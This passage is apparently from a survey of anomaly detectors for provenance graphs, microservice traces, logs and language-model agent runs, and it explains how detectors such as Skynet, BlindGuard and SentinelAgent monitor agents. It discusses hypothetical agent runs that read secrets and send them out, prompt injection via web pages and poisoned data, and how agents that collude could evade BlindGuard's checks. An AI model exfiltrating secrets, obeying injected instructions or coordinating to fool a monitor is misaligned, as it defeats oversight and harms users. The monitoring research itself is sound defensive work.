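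Another scheme scored whole batches of events, so harmless events in the same batch as an attack counted as part of it. The third marked everything descended from the attack's starting point, including the normal work that a hijacked program kept doing. When the researchers checked the DARPA recordings by hand, they found 41 to 123 malicious nodes where earlier work had marked thousands. Such counts can differ widely, as shown by the figure of up to 30,000 for the two-day attack that Wang and colleagues described.

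Comparisons between detectors had problems too. Researchers often tuned their own system extensively and left the others untuned. Some systems learned their text representations partly from the test data, which would be unavailable in real use. For others, researchers set thresholds by hand or by splitting the scores into clusters. Bilot and colleagues point out that clustering can depend on an attack being present, since a method that always flags the higher-scoring of two clusters will flag something even when there is no attack.

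Results also varied widely between training runs of the same system with the same settings, although most papers reported only one run. Such checks take considerable extra computation, and the full 2025 study took 453 days.

With Orthrus, the group aimed to produce alerts that analysts could use. Like Kairos, it predicts event types, but it then traces connections from the flagged nodes to reconstruct the attack. *ORTHRUS* (2025) reports that this left several orders of magnitude fewer nodes to inspect manually than five earlier systems did. Better labels helped reveal that difference, because detectors could score better under the old labelling schemes by flagging large neighbourhoods.

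Attacks may be easier to detect in these recordings than on a real computer. Bilot and Pasquier cite concerns that the recordings' harmless background activity is partly synthetic and that the attacks are unusually conspicuous.

### A list of familiar programs

In August 2026, Guerra and colleagues tried an even simpler baseline, an *allowlist* that records the names and paths of all programs seen in training and flags any process whose program name or path is new. It involves no learning and no graph. They compared it with Velox, Orthrus, MAGIC and their own graph model, Theseus, on four DARPA recordings.

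They used labels for individual processes and excluded known recording errors from the scoring. Each learned detector's threshold was its highest score on benign validation data. The table gives each method's F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, and its *average precision*, which measures how well the method places attack processes at the top of its ranking.

| Recording | F1, allowlist | Best F1, learned detectors | Best average precision | Best ROC-AUC |
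|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.266 | 0.842 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.943 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 | 0.062 | 0.997 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.551 | 0.994 |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four recordings, but its scores were also poor. On Cadets, 43% of the processes it flagged belonged to an attack, but its F1 of 0.021 implies that it found only about 1% of the attack processes. It is a useful baseline for measuring what the more complex detectors add, but it is not an adequate defence.

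The results look much better in the ROC-AUC column. MAGIC reached 0.997 on Trace, but its average precision there was only 0.006. The two scores differ so much because attack processes are rare. A ROC-AUC of 0.997 means that an attack process scores above 99.7% of harmless ones on average. If there are 100,000 harmless processes, about 300 would still score higher, and an analyst working down the list would see those first.

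A detector can also score a high ADP while finding little of an attack. Velox's ADP on Cadets was 0.870, close to the strong result of 2025, and 88% of the processes it flagged were part of an attack. But its F1 was 0.007, because it missed nearly all the attack processes. The few it found may be enough to start an investigation, though the analyst would still have to find the rest.

Guerra and colleagues also confirmed that results can depend heavily on chance during training. At its threshold on Cadets, Orthrus had a mean precision of 0.600 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.548. Three runs with perfect precision and two with zero would give these figures. In that case, a paper that reported a single run could have shown either perfect precision or zero.

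Theia was the one recording where a graph model had a clear advantage over the other learned detectors. At its preset threshold, Theseus still had a slightly lower F1 (0.251) than the allowlist (0.273). When Guerra and colleagues lowered the threshold to 60% of the preset value, its F1 rose to 0.623, with a false positive rate of only 0.03%. However, they found this improvement by trying different thresholds on labelled data.

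They attribute the difference to Theia's records containing more information. They scored each recording by multiplying the entropy of its text, a measure of variety, by the share of descriptive fields that were filled in. Theia scored 6.72, with 87% of its fields filled in, while the other three scored between 1.74 and 3.97. Cadets had only 130 different command strings for nearly 225,000 processes, and FiveDirections recorded a command for just 3.1% of its processes. A more powerful model has little to learn from such records. But the recordings also differ in their attacks, normal workloads and graph structure, so comparing four of them can't establish that richer text caused the improvement.

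## How are abnormal call patterns found in distributed services and logs?

Companies that run large online services use related detectors to find faults in their software. Such a service usually consists of many small programs, or *microservices*, that call each other over a network. A user's request, such as placing an order, sets off a series of calls. Tracing software attaches an identifier to the request, which each program passes on, and records when every call started and ended. Each timed call is a *span* and includes a reference to the span that called it, so the trace of one request forms a tree of execution edges.

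In a hypothetical shop, the checkout service calls the stock, risk check and payment services, and the payment service calls a bank. The table gives the duration of each call in milliseconds for an ordinary order and two faulty ones.

| Call path | Ordinary | No risk check | Slow bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkout | 480 | 420 | 3,180 |
| checkout → stock | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| checkout → risk check | 60 | no call | 60 |
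| checkout → payment | 330 | 330 | 3,030 |
| checkout → payment → bank | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |

Operators look for two kinds of fault, a wrong structure and a wrong duration. *Chain-Aware Encoding for Microservice Trace Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a skipped risk check as its main example, because every remaining call can finish on time and report success. An order processed without the check is even faster than an ordinary one. The paper also cites a finding from WeBank, a Chinese online bank, where hand-written rules missed 20% of anomalies because nothing in the individual calls looked wrong.

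Traces miss some faults. *FC-ADL* (2025) points out that they mostly reveal changed call chains and slow calls. If two services share a machine and one uses up the processor, the other slows down even though neither called the other, and a detector that follows the calls may identify the wrong service as the cause.

### TraceAnomaly and likelihood

TraceAnomaly, a detector from 2020, turns each trace into a list of numbers with a fixed position for each call path. That position holds the response time if the call happened and a placeholder if it didn't. According to the survey *Anomaly Detection and Failure Root Cause Analysis in (Micro)Service-Based Cloud Applications* (2021), the detector first checks each trace for call paths that never occurred in training, since the list has no position for them. It then scores the remaining traces by how likely they are under a model of normal traces.

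The model is a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers, adds random noise to them and rebuilds the input from the result. For each position, it gives an expected value x̂ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much the value normally varies. *Praxium* (2026) describes the resulting score as a reconstruction probability, and a low probability marks an anomaly.

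A simpler autoencoder gives only x̂, and its anomaly score is the *reconstruction error*, usually (x − x̂)². A *likelihood* also takes the normal variation into account. If the values follow a bell curve, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is

−log p(x) = (x − x̂)² / 2σ² + log σ + a constant.

Suppose a stock call and a payment call each take 30 milliseconds longer than expected. The squared error is 900 for both. If stock calls normally vary by 2 milliseconds and payment calls by 100, the first term is 112.5 for stock and 0.045 for payment, so only the stock call is suspicious.

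The network can also learn which calls occur together. For example, it is normal for an order that fails at the stock check to have no risk check or payment, but a payment without a risk check is abnormal.

### When a broken trace looks more likely than a normal one

Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Microservice Traces through Graph VAE*, model the call tree instead of a list of call paths. Their detector, TraceVAE, compresses the tree's shape and the durations of its calls into two separate sets of numbers. Its anomaly score is based on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), as in the formula above. They found that for some types of anomaly, abnormal traces have a lower NLL than normal ones, so the score ranks them as less anomalous.

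A trace that breaks off early can look more normal than a complete one because its likelihood is the product of fewer probabilities. Suppose a normal trace has ten calls and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.35, so the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 1.05. Another trace breaks off after two calls, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Its second call is less likely than any call in the normal trace, but the product is 0.45, so the NLL is only 0.80.

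Xie and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the average NLL of a group of traces into two parts:

average NLL = KL(q‖p) + H(q).

Here p is the model and q is the actual distribution of the group. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits the group. H(q) is the group's entropy, which is higher the more its traces vary. A detector should respond to the divergence, but the score also includes the entropy. With a well-trained model, normal traces might have a divergence of 0.1 and an entropy of 6, for a score of 6.1. A group of short, broken traces might have a divergence of 3 but an entropy of only 1, for a score of 4, which is lower even though the model fits them far worse.

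TraceVAE uses three corrections to narrow this gap in entropy. The first adjusts the score for the number of calls. In the example, dividing by that number gives 0.11 for the normal trace and 0.40 for the broken one, which restores the right order. The second sets a minimum for σ, because a call with an almost constant duration would otherwise make log σ strongly negative and lower the score of the whole trace. The third rescales the terms for yes-or-no and multiple-choice features, such as whether one service called another and which service it was.

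These corrections don't guarantee a correct ranking. For instance, averaging over calls can hide a single bad call in a long trace. But they do show that how unlikely a trace is under a model of normal traces may not match how abnormal it is, even when the model has learned the normal traces well.

### Predicting the next log event

Many programs write log messages but produce no call tree. *Log-based software monitoring* (2019) describes DeepLog, a 2017 method that treats these messages much like words in a sentence. DeepLog first reduces each message to its fixed wording, so "received block 17" and "received block 18" become the same event. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, then predicts the next event from the last few. DeepLog flags the actual event if it isn't among the g most probable ones.

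The choice of g can determine whether DeepLog detects a skipped step. In the shop example, the network might assign a probability of 0.95 to a risk check after the stock call and 0.03 to a payment. If the payment comes directly after the stock call, DeepLog flags the skipped risk check with g = 1 but not with g = 2, because payment ranks second despite its low probability.

Researchers mostly evaluate DeepLog and its successors on a few public data sets. *Leveraging Log Instructions in Log-based Anomaly Detection* (2022) names HDFS and BGL as the most used. HDFS contains logs from a distributed file system, and researchers group its messages by the block of data they mention, which gives one sequence per block. BGL comes from a supercomputer and has labels for individual messages. To get labelled sequences, researchers cut such logs into windows and label a window anomalous if it contains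 at least one anomalous message. *Try with Simpler* (2023) used windows of 120 messages for some of its data.

This labelling rule can make the order of events irrelevant. If a window of 120 messages contains one hardware failure message that never appears in normal windows, a program can find the window by looking for new messages, without considering their order.

*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024) examined six public data sets, including HDFS and BGL, and found that most of the anomalies had little to do with the order of events. Simple techniques, such as looking for new types of event or unusual numbers of events, were enough for high detection rates.

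A method that ignores order can also score well on these data sets, so a high score is poor evidence that a neural network has learned anything useful about sequences. Velox raised the same doubt about provenance graphs by performing well while hardly using the graph. Order may still matter for other faults, but testing that requires data in which abnormal and normal sequences contain the same events in similar numbers.

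### Where trace detectors stand

Treating a call tree as a flat sequence also loses the hierarchy of calls and the fact that some of them run in parallel, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *DeepTraLog*. If checkout calls stock and the risk check at the same time, either may come first in the log, although the structure is identical. Several later detectors therefore use the tree. GTrace, for example, groups traces with the same structure and predicts their durations from that structure. *From Point-wise to Group-wise* (2023) reports that GTrace ran 21.9 to 28.2 times faster than existing detectors and raised the best F1 by 2.31% to 40.92%.

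*TADBench*, a public benchmark, compares seven trace anomaly detectors on five labelled data sets. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, for four of the detectors. Unlike the other three, PUTraceAD learns from some labelled anomalies.

| Detector | TrainTicket | GAIA | AIOps2020 | AIOps2022 | AIOps2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAnomaly | 62.6 | 46.3 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 55.4 |
| TraceVAE | 97.3 | 90.9 | 57.1 | 78.9 | 74.0 |
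| GTrace | 99.4 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 76.5 | 70.3 |
| PUTraceAD | 95.4 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 68.1 | 74.7 |

TraceVAE and GTrace have nearly perfect scores on TrainTicket, a demonstration system for booking train tickets, but neither scores above 80% on any of the three AIOps data sets. On AIOps2020, TraceVAE scores only slightly higher than the much older TraceAnomaly. GTrace, the newer of the two tree models, has a lower F1 than TraceVAE on three of the five data sets.

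These rankings may be unreliable, because some of the benchmark's figures contradict each other. The benchmark also lists each detector's accuracy, the share of all traces it classifies correctly. A detector with accuracy a can have an F1 of at most 2a/(1 + a), which it reaches when all the traces it classifies correctly are bad ones. GTrace's accuracy on TrainTicket is 80.3%, which limits its F1 to 89.1%, yet the benchmark gives 99.4%. On AIOps2022, GTrace's accuracy and F1 are possible together only if at most 16% of the traces were bad, while those of another detector, TraceCRL, require at least 36%, so the two detectors' results can't come from the same test. *TADBench* lets users test structural and duration faults separately, so some figures may come from different tests.

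Xu and colleagues tested fewer methods but described their test in more detail. Their detector, ChainLSTM, predicts the next event, as DeepLog does, but labels each call with the whole chain of calls that led to it. Their TrainTicket recording contains 23 kinds of call and 59 combinations of call and chain. They trained on normal traces only, then created faults in copies of other normal traces. For duration faults, they made one call 10 to 50 times slower, and for structural faults, they deleted, swapped or duplicated calls.

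| Detector | F1 | Duration faults found | Structural faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 67.7% | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| DeepLog | 89.0% | 97.7% | 75.1% |
| ChainLSTM | 94.3% | 97.5% | 99.1% |

The isolation forest is a simple method that flags traces it can separate from the rest with few random cuts. It used seven summary features per trace and found more of the duration faults than either neural network, which suggests that calls slowed at least tenfold are easy to detect. It missed nearly all the structural faults, so on this test the sequence of calls carried information that the seven features lacked.

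The chains account for only 1.1 of the 5.3 F1 points by which ChainLSTM beats DeepLog. When Xu and colleagues ran their full detector without the chains, it still reached an F1 of 93.2%. The rest of the lead comes from other differences, such as flagging events by their probability instead of their rank. The traces were also short, with a median of three calls, which leaves little room for chains to help. The TrainTicket recording in *TADBench* averages 39 calls per trace, so results on the two datasets aren't comparable even though both are called TrainTicket.

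Half the traces in the test by Xu and colleagues were faulty, and they warn that false alarms could be a much greater burden in real use. ChainLSTM flagged 140 of the 1,380 normal traces, a false positive rate of about 10%. If one trace in a hundred were faulty, 10,000 traces would produce about 98 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, and precision would drop from 90.7% to about 9%. Xu and colleagues also chose some detection thresholds using labelled faults made in the same way as those in the test, which operators looking for unknown faults can't do.

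### New paths in services and agents

ChainLSTM flags any combination of call and chain that was absent from its training data. This works while the software stays the same, but a new release can add legitimate chains that would also be flagged. Xu and colleagues propose a less strict rule, which they haven't yet tested on software that changes. When a new chain leads to a known call, the detector adds up the probabilities of all known chains that end in that call. If the total is high, the call was expected, and the new chain is probably legitimate.

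The softer rule may well miss the same real faults as DeepLog, because adding up the probabilities of the chains discards which chain occurred. DeepLog uses only the call and not the chain, and it missed all 24 test traces in which a deleted call gave a familiar security check a new chain.

Service operators can link most new paths to a release and retrain the detector on traces of the new version. Between releases the code doesn't change, so only certain sequences of calls are possible. For the same reason, the store of sendmail's system-call sequences soon had few new ones to add.

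An agent can take a new path without anyone changing its code. Suppose the bug-fixing agent from run N writes a short script to reproduce the crash before it edits parse.py. No earlier run contained that step, so a check for unseen paths would flag it, even though the agent fixed the bug and arguably worked more carefully than usual. A missing step may not be a fault either. The shop's code is supposed to call the risk check for every order, so an order without that call is a fault, but an agent that skips reading a file may already have found what it needed in the bug report.

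## How do detectors score the runs of language-model agents?

An agent can take a new path when nothing is wrong, so a detector needs something better than a list of known paths to judge its runs. The simplest method only checks whether a run repeats itself, without using earlier runs.

### Repetition within one run

In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) look for agents that repeat work without producing anything new. They distinguish these bad cycles from productive ones, in which repeated calls make progress. Bad cycles waste money without causing an error message.

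Their method puts the steps of a run in order of time and counts how often each stretch of three or more consecutive steps occurs. If the counts have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a stretch S that occurs w(S) times is suspicious when

w(S) > μ + kσ,

where the developer chooses k. No stretch occurs twice in runs N and U, so every count is 1, σ is 0 and the method flags nothing. In run L, with steps labelled by role, the stretch edit–tests–edit occurs five times. The mean count is 1.65 and the standard deviation is 1.21. With k at 0.5, the threshold is 2.26, so L is suspicious.

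However, a run with only two retries would also count as suspicious, because the stretch edit–tests–edit occurs twice and the threshold for that run is only 1.28. Such runs are ordinary for the bug-fixing agent, so this test alone would cause many false alarms.

George and colleagues therefore add a second test that compares what the steps produced. A neural network turns each output into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The test confirms a bad cycle if two steps called by the same parent have embeddings with a *cosine similarity* above 0.83, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. If the tests in L printed five similar failure reports, these would confirm the cycle, even if each edit had fixed part of the bug. George and colleagues had a related problem in their stock-market application, where the price histories of two companies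 had similar embeddings although the prices differed substantially.

The method is strictly unsupervised and doesn't need a reference set. But George and colleagues found the best values for k and the similarity threshold by trying several on labelled runs. An operator without labels would have to guess these values or use theirs.

### Paths and conditions from normal runs

*TraceAegis* is a one-class detector that checks a run against rules learned from normal runs. It uses only the order, inputs and outputs of tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It therefore works even if the agent's prompts and reasoning are confidential.

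Its main example is an assistant that directs patients to hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order. To avoid storing every possible order, the detector sorts tools into levels. Looking up symptoms is on level 1, analysing the patient's description on level 2, and the departments on level 3. It then splits the patient's path into two units:

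- symptoms → analysis → orthopaedics
- symptoms → analysis → psychiatry

Both orders give the same two units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred, for example that patients with knee or arm pain went to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new run as abnormal if it contains an unknown unit or a known unit under the wrong conditions. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second. The detector only labels runs as normal or abnormal, so it can't rank them by how abnormal they are.

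N would pass both checks. U would fail the first, because no normal run of the bug-fixing agent sent a web request. L would probably pass, since repeating known tools creates no new units. The detector might also accept a run in which the agent ran the tests before its edit but not after. This is because the retries in the reference set include edits both before and after tests, and the detector treats tools on the same level as interchangeable if they occur in both orders.

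Adding runs to the reference set can add permitted relations between tools but never remove any. If the developer mistakenly includes even one run like U, its path stays permitted no matter how many good runs they add later.

### Runs as points in space

Many general-purpose detectors need each item as a fixed-length list of numbers. Ma and colleagues built such lists from token counts and embeddings for the detectors in their benchmark. If we record only the number of steps, edits and web requests for the bug-fixing agent, N becomes (5, 1, 0), U becomes (5, 0, 1) and L becomes (15, 6, 0). Normal runs with one and two retries become (7, 2, 0) and (9, 3, 0).

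An *isolation forest* consists of many random trees. To build a tree, the program takes a sample of runs, picks one of the numbers and cuts at a random value between the smallest and largest in the sample. It keeps cutting each part in the same way until every run is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Unusual runs tend to be alone after few cuts. If h is the average number of cuts for a run and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, the score is

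s = 2^(−h/c).

A run that needs the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs very few scores close to 1.

Suppose a developer fits the forest on unscreened data that include U and L. If a sample contains L and the first cut is on the number of steps, the cut falls between 5 and 15 and has a 60% chance of landing above 9, which separates L from all the other runs. A cut on web requests separates U just as quickly, so both get high scores.

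Fitting the forest only on trusted runs gives a worse result here. None of those runs contains a web request, so the trees never split on the number of web requests. Their splits on the number of steps all fall between 5 and 9, so L always falls on the same side as an ordinary run with two retries. L therefore gets the same score as that run, and U gets the same score as N.

*Support vector data description* (SVDD) is usually one-class. It looks for the smallest sphere that encloses most of the normal runs. For a sphere with centre a and radius R, it chooses a, R and the slacks ξᵢ to

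minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack ξᵢ lets run i lie outside the sphere, and C sets the penalty for this. A new run's score is its squared distance from the centre minus R², so a run with a score above 0 lies outside the sphere. If the sphere must enclose all three types of normal run, its centre is (7, 2, 0) and R² is 5.

| Run | Squared distance from centre | Score |
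|---|---|---|
| N | 5 | 0 |
| One retry | 0 | −5 |
| Two retries | 5 | 0 |
| U | 9 | 4 |
| L | 80 | 75 |

SVDD flags both U and L, but L scores much higher because the number of steps can differ by more than the number of web requests. Developers often prevent this by dividing each number by its spread in the normal runs. That doesn't work here because the number of web requests doesn't vary across the normal runs. The scores also depend on which numbers the developer records. If the developer had recorded only the number of steps, U and N would be the same point and get the same score.

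### Rebuilding a run

Counts for a whole run also discard its order. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the order with autoencoders that read a run as a sequence. One autoencoder reconstructs measurements of each agent's turn, such as its duration, tokens and number of tools used. Another reconstructs embeddings of what the language model wrote. A third reconstructs the compressed versions from both. The anomaly score is the average reconstruction error.

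The autoencoders train only on benign logs, so this part of LumiMAS is one-class. L would probably get a high anomaly score based on the measurements because it has far more steps than the normal runs. U is as short as N, so detecting it would depend more on its text and its choice of tools.

Solomon and colleagues used labels to set the threshold, picking the value that gave the highest F1 on 200 logs, half of which contained a failure or an attack. They then tested the detector on another 200 logs for each application, with the same split, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows results for agents driven by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

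| Problem | Accuracy, measurements | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, combined | False positive rate, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.116 |
| Biased answers | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.326 |
| Malicious instructions from the user (average of three attacks) | 0.713 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.238 |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.060 |
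| Poisoned database | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.477 | 0.654 |

The web-page attack was the easiest to detect. It led the agent to follow one deceptive link after another, a pattern that also showed up in simple measurements. For the poisoned database, the text alone carried some signal, but the combined detector did slightly worse than guessing.

With the three user attacks counted separately, the combined detector had an average accuracy of 0.750, an F1 of 0.754 and a false positive rate of 0.267, and it found 76.8% of the bad runs. It was more accurate on average than the existing methods Solomon and colleagues compared it with, but their text autoencoder alone had an average accuracy of 0.771. The combined detector would be hard to use as an alarm because, if one run in a hundred were bad, 10,000 runs would produce about 77 correct alarms and 2,640 false ones. Having a language model review the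 flagged logs cut the false positive rate by about 60%, which would still leave roughly 1,000 false alarms. The autoencoders are fast enough to check every run, taking 0.057 seconds per decision on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest method based on a language model.

DOMINANT applies the same idea to a graph. Its encoder mixes each node's attributes with those of its neighbours and compresses the result into a short list of numbers, zᵢ. From these lists it rebuilds both the edges and the attributes. It predicts an edge between nodes i and j from the product zᵢ·zⱼ, which is large when the two lists are similar. The score of node i adds the two errors:

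score(i) = (1 − α)‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖ + α‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖.

Here aᵢ records which nodes are joined to node i, xᵢ contains its attributes, and the hats mark the rebuilt versions. The developer chooses α, which sets how much the attributes count. Suppose DOMINANT rebuilds the secrets step in U mostly as an edit, with an attribute error of 1.27 and an edge error of 0.36. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.82, compared with 0.36 if only the edges counted.

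The developer also has to combine these node scores into one score for the run. If the run's score is its highest node score, a single odd step would be enough to get U flagged, while an average could hide the same step in a long run. L would probably get a low average because each of its edits and tests has familiar neighbours.

DOMINANT's standard edge prediction also ignores direction, because zᵢ·zⱼ equals zⱼ·zᵢ. If the developer merges repeated steps, L differs from N only by the edge from tests back to edit. N already has an edge from edit to tests, so the two graphs are identical without directions or counts. DOMINANT can be one-class or unsupervised, depending on its training data.

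### Comparing agents in a team

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents agents as nodes in a graph, where an edge means that one agent passes its output to another. Graph detectors often look for unusual connections, but the paper points out that a malicious agent can have normal connections and differ only in what its messages mean. *BlindGuard* therefore scores agents by their messages.

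BlindGuard turns each agent's latest response into an embedding. It combines this with the average of the neighbours' embeddings and the average for the whole team, and a small neural network converts the result into a list zᵢ. To train the network without examples of attacks, Miao and colleagues disturb the embeddings of some normal agents:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖.

The vector ε points in a random direction, and α sets the size of the disturbance relative to the original embedding. Training makes normal agents' lists similar to each other and different from disturbed agents' lists. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may not resemble random noise, and they train on similarities partly so that the network doesn't just memorise the artificial attacks.

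In use, an agent's score is minus its average similarity to the whole team of n agents, itself included:

s(i) = −(1/n) Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Suppose three of four agents have similarities of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the fourth. The fourth scores −0.325 and the others score −0.725, so the fourth is the most suspicious. BlindGuard then cuts the fourth agent's connections to the rest of the team. If an attacker controls two of the four agents and makes them agree, all four score −0.525. If the attacker controls three this way, the honest agent gets the highest score.

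BlindGuard describes its detector as unsupervised, but the detector trains only on graphs without attacks, so it is one-class in the sense used here. It also can't distinguish N, U and L, because each has only one agent. That agent's similarity to itself is always 1, so every run scores −1.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* describes XG-Guard, a detector that examines individual tokens (words or parts of words) as well as whole responses. A malicious instruction may take up only a few words of a long response, and an embedding of the whole response can hide it. XG-Guard calculates an average theme for each conversation and measures how far each agent is from it, once using whole responses and once using tokens. It trains only on normal conversations, learning to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation rather than another's. Like BlindGuard,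 it is one-class and assumes that most agents in a conversation are honest. With only one agent, as in N, U and L, the theme is that agent's own text.

XG-Guard then combines the two scores, after putting them on a common scale:

final score = response score + covariance × token score.

The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. With a covariance of −0.6, an agent with a response score of 1.5 and a token score of −1 gets a final score of 1.5 + (−0.6 × −1) = 2.1. The formula reverses the token scores when the covariance is negative because a few suspicious words can distort the token-level theme. However, this favors the response scores even though the token scores are meant to catch attacks that whole responses hide. The token scores also show which words contributed most to an alarm.

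### Skynet

Skynet scores the graph of a whole run, so it works for single agents as well as teams. Each node is a step, with attributes for the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. Edges show the order of steps, delegation, data flow and messages, so the graph contains both execution and dependency edges.

Zhang and colleagues start from four properties of normal runs. For every normal run in the training data, they create altered copies that each break one of these properties.

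| Property | In a normal run | In the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Agents do work that fits their role | An agent does something outside its role |
| Provenance and trust | Steps use information from expected sources | One step uses an unusual source |
| Dependency and coordination | Prerequisites and hand-offs fit together | One hand-off edge is missing or added |
| Stability | Retries and loops stay within limits | A retry or loop goes on for too long |

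Zhang and colleagues make the alterations as small as possible because random changes to a graph often produce runs so strange that a network can recognise them without learning much about normal behaviour. They also make harmless copies by rewording notes, swapping independent steps or cutting a run short. The shortened copies prepare the detector to score runs still in progress.

Two separate neural networks, called encoders, then turn each graph into lists of numbers. The semantic encoder produces a list h from the attributes. The structural encoder produces a list t from features such as a step's number of edges, its distance from the start and end of the run, and how much of the run depends on it. Zhang and colleagues keep the encoders separate because an attack may use ordinary actions but change how information flows, while an internal failure may involve unusual actions but leave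 the flow unchanged.

Training pulls each run towards its harmless copy and pushes it away from its altered copies and from other runs. For the semantic encoder, the loss for run i is

−log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(hᵢ, h)/τ) ].

Here hᵢ⁺ belongs to the harmless copy, and the sum covers that copy, the altered copies and harmless copies of other runs. A small τ makes the most similar graphs count much more than the rest. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a run has a similarity of 0.9 with its harmless copy, 0.8 with one altered copy and 0.1 with another run. The loss is 0.31, and nearly all of it comes from the altered copy. If training reduces the run's similarity with the altered copy to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.003. The structural encoder uses the same formula, and the total loss weights the semantic part by 0.6 and the structural part by 0.4.

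After training, Skynet joins the two lists into z = (h, √λ t), with λ at 1.2, so squared differences in structure count 1.2 times as much as squared differences in meaning. It then uses *k-means*, a method that groups nearby points, to sort the normal runs into 150 clusters. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest cluster centre cₖ:

S(G) = minₖ ‖z(G) − cₖ‖².

Skynet uses many centres because normal runs can be very different from each other. In a simplified two-dimensional example, suppose runs without retries cluster around (0, 0) and runs with retries cluster around (4, 0). If run U is at (1, 3) and run L is at (5.5, 1), U scores 10 and L scores 3.25. With a single centre at (2, 0), U would still score 10, but L would score 13.25 and rank first.

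Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using only the scores of the 4,494 normal runs they trained on, about 30 per cluster. A limit of 1% would leave at most 44 of these runs above the threshold. However, the same runs also trained the encoders and determined the cluster centres, so they may lie closer to the centres than new normal runs do. More than 1% of new normal runs could then score above the threshold. A developer can check this on normal runs left out of training, but must still trust that those runs are normal.

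Skynet is one-class, so its clusters also depend on the training runs being normal. If the training data included enough runs like U, k-means might give them their own centre, and later runs like U would score close to 0.

With clean training data, N should lie near a centre. U should score higher because it made a web request and lacks an edit. Reading secrets may not raise its score, because if the agent opens secrets and source files with the same tool, the two steps may have identical attributes. L resembles the altered copies with overlong retries, so training would tend to push it away from normal runs even though it fixed the bug.

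Zhang and colleagues argue that Skynet can also detect unknown attacks because it never trains on known ones. But they chose the four properties partly because known problems break them. Prompt injection, for instance, often breaks roles and provenance, and runaway retries break stability. So although no run has a label, the altered copies still reflect human knowledge about what tends to go wrong. A new attack may well score high if it breaks one of these properties, but there is little reason to expect a high score for the booking with a stale price, which breaks none of them in any obvious way.

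### Checking a graph against policies

SentinelAgent, developed by He and colleagues, uses language models to check the nodes and edges of a run's graph against security policies, rather than measuring how far the run is from normal ones. One model looks for invented tool calls and attempts to bypass an agent's safety rules. Another tool checks messages between agents for planted instructions.

SentinelAgent also compares paths through the graph with a library of attack paths. A language model drafts this library from the system's configuration, and security experts correct the draft. To avoid too many false alarms, He and colleagues decided against treating every path outside the expected ones as a possible attack. When a run matches an attack path, SentinelAgent checks the run's nodes and edges again with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person.

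SentinelAgent relies on policies and attack paths that specify in advance what counts as suspicious, so it is neither unsupervised nor one-class. It would flag U if a policy prohibited the agent from reading secrets or sending them out, even if many earlier runs had done the same. N and L would pass unless a policy limited the number of retries. Because its language models read the text of the messages, SentinelAgent might also detect the poisoned bug-report template, which detectors that look for rarity miss because it affects every run.

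SentinelAgent's results depend on how complete its policies are and how well its language models apply them. He and colleagues tested it in two case studies, one on an email assistant and one on Microsoft's general-purpose agent system Magentic-One. Two case studies are too few to estimate how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms. They also assume that attackers can't compromise SentinelAgent itself, which is a strong assumption because its language models read messages that attackers may have written.

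## How well do the detectors do when labels are available to check them?

Since late 2025, researchers have described several collections of labelled runs that are large enough to measure how often a detector is wrong. Similar detectors do little better than guessing on one collection and look nearly perfect on another, mostly because the researchers labelled different things in each.

### Single actions in an escape room

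Ma and colleagues built MAADBench from 200 generated escape rooms. Teams of agents worked through them on five backbones, with and without tools, producing 5,200 traces. The agents follow a fixed routine for each puzzle. An observer picks the real clue out of several notes, and a solver works out the maths or coding problem in it. The observer then finds the instrument the clue refers to, and an item manager adds the solver's answer to the instrument's reading. In one puzzle the answer is 1,000,016 kelvin and the thermometer reads 88 °C, so the new reading should be 1,000,104 °C. The labels come from known answers like this one.

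The detectors score each of these actions separately, so a run with one mistake adds one anomalous item and several normal ones to the test. Ma and colleagues tried 25 methods on 17,180 actions, of which 19.68% were wrong. The table shows a selection of the methods.

| Labels available to the detector | Detector | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Four Gemma 4 language models | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| None | Isolation forest | 0.54 |
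| Normal actions only | DOMINANT | 0.70 |
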